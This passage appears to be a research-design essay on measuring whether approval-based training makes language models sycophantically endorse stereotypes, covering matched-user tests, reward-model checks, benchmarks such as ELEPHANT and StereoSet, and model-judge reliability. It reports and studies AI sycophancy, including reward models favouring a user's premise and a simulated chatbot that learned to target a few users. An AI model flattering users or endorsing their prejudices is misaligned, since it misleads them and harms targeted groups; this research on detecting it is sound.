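*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) is the closest published study to this part of the design, but it changed a model's instructions instead of its training. Prompts that encouraged sycophancy made one Mistral model's output 5 to 15 percentage points more biased, as judged by a panel of other models. This suggests that sycophancy and stereotyping can rise together, but it does not show that training on people's approval would produce either.

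### Raters whose prejudice is known beforehand

The raters should be people whose prejudices the researchers have already measured. The researchers could do this with a questionnaire a few weeks earlier, mixing the relevant items with unrelated ones to make the purpose harder to guess. The raters would then see pairs of replies, similar in length and tone, and choose between one that endorses a stereotype and one that doesn't.

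Prejudiced and unprejudiced raters should both judge replies to users who hold a stereotype and to users who don't. If unprejudiced raters prefer the reply that endorses the stereotype, but only when the user holds it, they are probably rewarding support for the user. If prejudiced raters prefer that reply whoever the user is, they are rewarding their own belief. Shapira and colleagues consider both motives plausible, and the remedy depends on which one is influencing the ratings. A more varied group of raters might dilute the influence of raters' own beliefs, but would do little about a general wish to be supportive.

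Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. A study should test this by having some raters write the prompts they judge, then comparing their choices with other people's choices on the same replies.

### Open and implied stereotypes

In the invented case of Paul's question about which districts to avoid, training made open accusations rarer and silent acceptance of his premise more common. The study should therefore score open and implied endorsements separately. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found a split between the two in older language models. When asked openly about African Americans, the models gave associations most like people's current stereotypes, which are the most positive that experiments have recorded. Their covert associations,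 with speakers of African American English, were most like stereotypes from the 1930s, the most negative on record.

### Claims that can be checked

Some of the claims should have known answers, such as "most immigrants in this town are unemployed" rather than "immigrants are lazy", which is too vague to check. Including true claims about groups would help identify a model that keeps its gap small by rejecting every unflattering statistic. Including false claims on other subjects would show whether the model treats prejudice differently from ordinary mistakes.

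The question Elle put to reward models, about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing, comes from BBQ, a benchmark of similar questions. In the first version, the right answer is "unknown", but a second version adds that the Christian man confessed. A model that still blames the Muslim in the second version is ignoring evidence, and one that still answers "unknown" is too cautious. Researchers could turn this into a matched-user test by adding a line in which the user says what they think of Muslims.

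### Results for each group

The study should report results separately for each kind of user, because an overall average can hide a change that affects only a few of them. If only 5% of users held the stereotype in the invented example, endorsement across all users would rise from 8.2% to 9.9%, which an evaluator might dismiss as noise. This is a practical concern, since the simulated therapy chatbot learned to single out just 2% of its users.

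A test should also report results separately for each category of stereotype, because opposite tendencies can cancel out in the overall figure. In tests by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, the reward model Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but in 64% of those about gender and 40% of those about religion.

If researchers test enough subgroups, some will show a large gap by chance. They should name the important subgroups in advance and check any surprising result on a new set of prompts.

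### Testing the reward model before training

Before training, researchers can check whether the reward model scores replies higher when they match a prejudice. They could adapt the method of Shapira and colleagues by writing 64 replies that endorse the stereotype and 64 that don't, then scoring all 128 twice, once after the prompt from the user who holds the stereotype and once after the other user's prompt.

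The same replies would follow both prompts, so comparing the two sets of scores would cancel most of the effect of tone and length, which the original method did not control. Each reply would have to make sense after either prompt, so none could begin with "You're right".

For each kind of user, the advantage of endorsing replies is their average score minus the average score of other replies. By the covariance theorem, weak optimization makes endorsement more common among users for whom this advantage is positive. In the invented result, endorsement rises from 12% to 27%, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. If all endorsing replies score alike, this rise requires an advantage of 1 point at an optimization pressure of 1, but only 0.25 points at a pressure of 4. People with a 0.25-point preference would choose the endorsing reply only 56% of the time, so a small survey of raters could easily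 miss it.

The gap can also grow while training makes endorsement rarer in both groups. Suppose endorsing replies score 0.1 points lower than the alternatives when the user holds the stereotype and 0.4 points lower when the user doesn't. At a pressure of 1, endorsement falls from 12% to 11% for users who hold the stereotype and from 8% to 5.5% for the others, so the gap widens from 4 to 5.5 points. A developer could truthfully announce that training had reduced stereotyping, even though it had done so less for users who hold the stereotype.

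*One Bias After Another* (2026) includes a similar test on factual questions, measuring how often a reward model switches from favouring the right answer to favouring a wrong one because the user suggested it. Skywork-Llama-8B did this on 12% of questions in one general knowledge set and 51% in a set of school maths problems. This variation is another reason to test stereotypes directly.

If the reward model favours endorsement, researchers can imitate training with less compute by applying best-of-*N* selection to the untrained model's replies. If the gap does not grow, they might decide that full training is not worth doing.

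### What stereotype benchmarks can supply

Existing benchmarks contain thousands of test items but no information about the user's beliefs. StereoSet gives a short context, such as "He is an Arab from the Middle East", and three continuations: one that fits the stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. WinoGender uses sentences about people in various occupations, each in versions that differ only in whether the pronoun is male, female or neutral.

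These tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the reward model ArmoRM-8B preferred the female version of WinoGender's sentences in 51% of pairs, which is close to an even split. On StereoSet, it preferred the stereotype in about 67% of the pairs about gender, more than any of the other four models they studied closely. The results can differ because WinoGender detects a preference for one gender, while StereoSet detects a preference for conventional ideas about both.

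The irrelevant continuations are useful because a model can avoid stereotypes by avoiding the subject. InternLM2-7B seemed the least prejudiced of the five on StereoSet, but it ranked the irrelevant sentence above the stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. A chatbot trained with such a reward might learn to change the subject, which would reduce its gap without improving its answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the share of pairs in which InternLM2-7B preferred the contradiction fell from 59% to about 45%. A study should use several phrasings of each item before attributing a change to training.

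### ELEPHANT and the two sides of a quarrel

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, present a benchmark for social sycophancy. One part of it tests whether a model sides with both parties to the same conflict. The researchers took 1,591 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. The model under test had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong. Its score is

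*S* = (pairs in which it clears both narrators) / (all pairs)

The 11 models averaged 48%, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. (A student project, Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, extended the test to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, and found less of this behaviour.)

Like the similar test by Naveed and Fain, this one needs no human baseline, but the rewriting can change the facts. In one original post, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. The mother's version describes a "much-needed night" out with coworkers, which a reader could reasonably judge less harshly.

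Researchers could adapt the test to prejudice by describing a quarrel between Paul and an immigrant neighbour, once from each person's side. A model that sided with whoever was speaking would get a high score, but one that always sided with Paul would score zero because its verdicts would be consistent. The test detects agreement with the speaker but misses a fixed bias against one group, so researchers should also count how often the model sides with each neighbour.

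ELEPHANT also measures framing sycophancy, which means accepting a doubtful premise, much as a reply can presuppose a stereotype. The models failed to challenge the premise of 86% of statements that rested on assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Cheng and colleagues also examined four sets of human and AI preferences. The preferred answers were more validating and less direct, but not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing. So chatbots often accept premises, but this evidence does not suggest that raters' approval is the cause. Researchers have yet to test whether raters respond in the same way to prejudiced premises.

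### Testing the chatbot that people use

Most researchers send their prompts through an API, a connection that lets software use a model directly. Klem and Peters cite a review that found 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. Ordinary users go through an app or website, where the company may add instructions, safety filters or memory.

To see whether this matters, Klem and Peters ran parts of ELEPHANT on four models and collected 57,000 responses. They asked each question once through the API at its standard settings and three times through the website, always in a new conversation. The table shows how often each model told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault.

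| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the models were about twice as likely to clear both sides on their websites, while DeepSeek was about half as likely. The results were stable across the three website runs, differing by little more than a percentage point. Klem and Peters couldn't determine which feature of the websites changed the models' answers. They suggest that instructions to be warm may have made three of the models more agreeable, and that DeepSeek's opposite result may reflect a cultural emphasis on harmony, but tested neither explanation.

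Gaps measured through an API may be too small or too large, and may rank models in the wrong order. Outsiders also struggle to compare commercial chatbots before and after training, because developers rarely release the earlier version. University researchers could run the whole study on open models, which anyone can download and train. Developers could run the matched-user test on each new release of their own chatbots, through the same website their customers use.

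### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

None of the tests so far measure how the replies affect people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for judging that influence, based on deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts. Organisers ask for their opinions before and after. If a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as this process does, the researchers regard its influence as more likely to be legitimate.

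In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. They discussed either one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals, or, in the control group, travel. Across the proposals, average opinions after the policy conversations tended to change in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls. There was no such relationship in the control group.

However, the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the chatbots did not. The average distance between the parties fell by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls. It rose by 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, which was not statistically significant. Opinions also spread out slightly after people talked to the chatbots, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference between the polls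 and the chatbots, but they did not test this.

Average changes in belief are an unreliable way to study prejudice. If prejudiced users became more prejudiced and others less so, the average change could still exactly match that in a deliberative poll. Researchers would have to make the comparison separately for people with different starting beliefs.

Measuring whether training favours prejudice would also need new polls. The 65 proposals concern taxes, energy, elections and chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because relevant information had changed since the last poll. A suitable poll would ask what people believe about immigrants themselves, not about immigration policy.

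### Who decides what counts as prejudice

Every measure in the study depends on a list of statements that someone has labelled as stereotypes. Researchers could write the list themselves, ask members of the groups concerned or poll the general public. But researchers may share political views, group members may disagree with one another, and most of the public may hold the prejudice in question.

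The existing tools involve similar choices. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's verdicts reflect Western, and particularly American, norms. Hewitt and colleagues point out that experts have to select the briefings for a deliberative poll, and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy.

Researchers can have several panels label the statements before anyone sees the results, then publish the gap under each panel's labels. No panel's list of prejudiced statements should include opinions on policy. If the gap grows by about 14 points whichever list the researchers use, the dispute over definitions hardly affects the conclusion. If it grows under only one panel's list, the finding depends on that panel's idea of prejudice.

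### How far to trust a model as judge

Tens of thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so a language model would have to label most of them. Measures that count words, like the Persuasion Bias Index, cannot replace the model because they measure how assertive a text is, not what it claims about a group.

Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed well with expert annotators on ELEPHANT's categories, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65 in every category. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Klem and Peters also used GPT-4o as the judge, with the same instructions, but on newer models' replies and with two new annotators. They got kappas between 0.19 and 0.34.

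One of their comparisons shows how agreement can look better than it is. GPT-4o and an annotator agreed on 64% of 100 replies about whether the reply accepted the user's framing. But GPT-4o said yes to 53% of the replies and the annotator to 31%, so they would have agreed on 49% by chance. Kappa is (0.64 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.3. The two annotators reached 0.62 with each other, so the task was not hopelessly subjective. (The test of whether a model clears both sides avoids this problem, because the model answers with a fixed label.)

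Random errors by a judge make the gap look smaller. Suppose the judge catches 80% of endorsements and wrongly flags 10% of other replies. The true rates of 27% and 9% would then appear as 28.9% and 16.3%, and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 12.6.

Judge errors that differ between groups of users are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the model endorsed the stereotype in 9% of replies, both to users who hold it and to users who don't. If the judge also wrongly flagged 20% of the remaining replies to holders and 10% of the remaining replies to others, the study would report a gap of about 9 points. The judge should therefore see the question and the reply without the line that states the user's belief. People should also check a sample of replies to each group from before and after training, with extra attention to implied stereotypes.

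### Protecting the people who take part

The raters would have to read replies that endorse prejudice. Some of these replies may insult them, and some may strengthen what they already believe. Researchers should tell them this before they agree to take part, let them skip items and let them leave without losing their pay. The session could end with accurate information or with a conversation like those that weakened belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

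Measuring people's prejudices also creates a sensitive record, so researchers should store the ratings and questionnaire answers separately from names and make sure nobody outside the study can link them.

Researchers can test a model's replies without a human audience, so they can do most of the work with written prompts. Simulated raters would also spare people from the content, but they might not share the human preferences the study is meant to measure. A sensible compromise is to collect a limited number of human ratings, test the reward model on them and train further models only if the reward model favours endorsement for at least some users.

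To learn whether such a model changes people's beliefs, researchers would have to let it talk to people. The study most needs people who already hold the prejudice, but they are also the most at risk. Researchers could reduce the risk by first comparing the accuracy-trained model with an ordinary chatbot, and by exposing people to the approval-trained model only in short sessions followed by an immediate correction. They shouldn't test the model on unsuspecting members of a public forum, as the r/changemyview researchers did with theirs.
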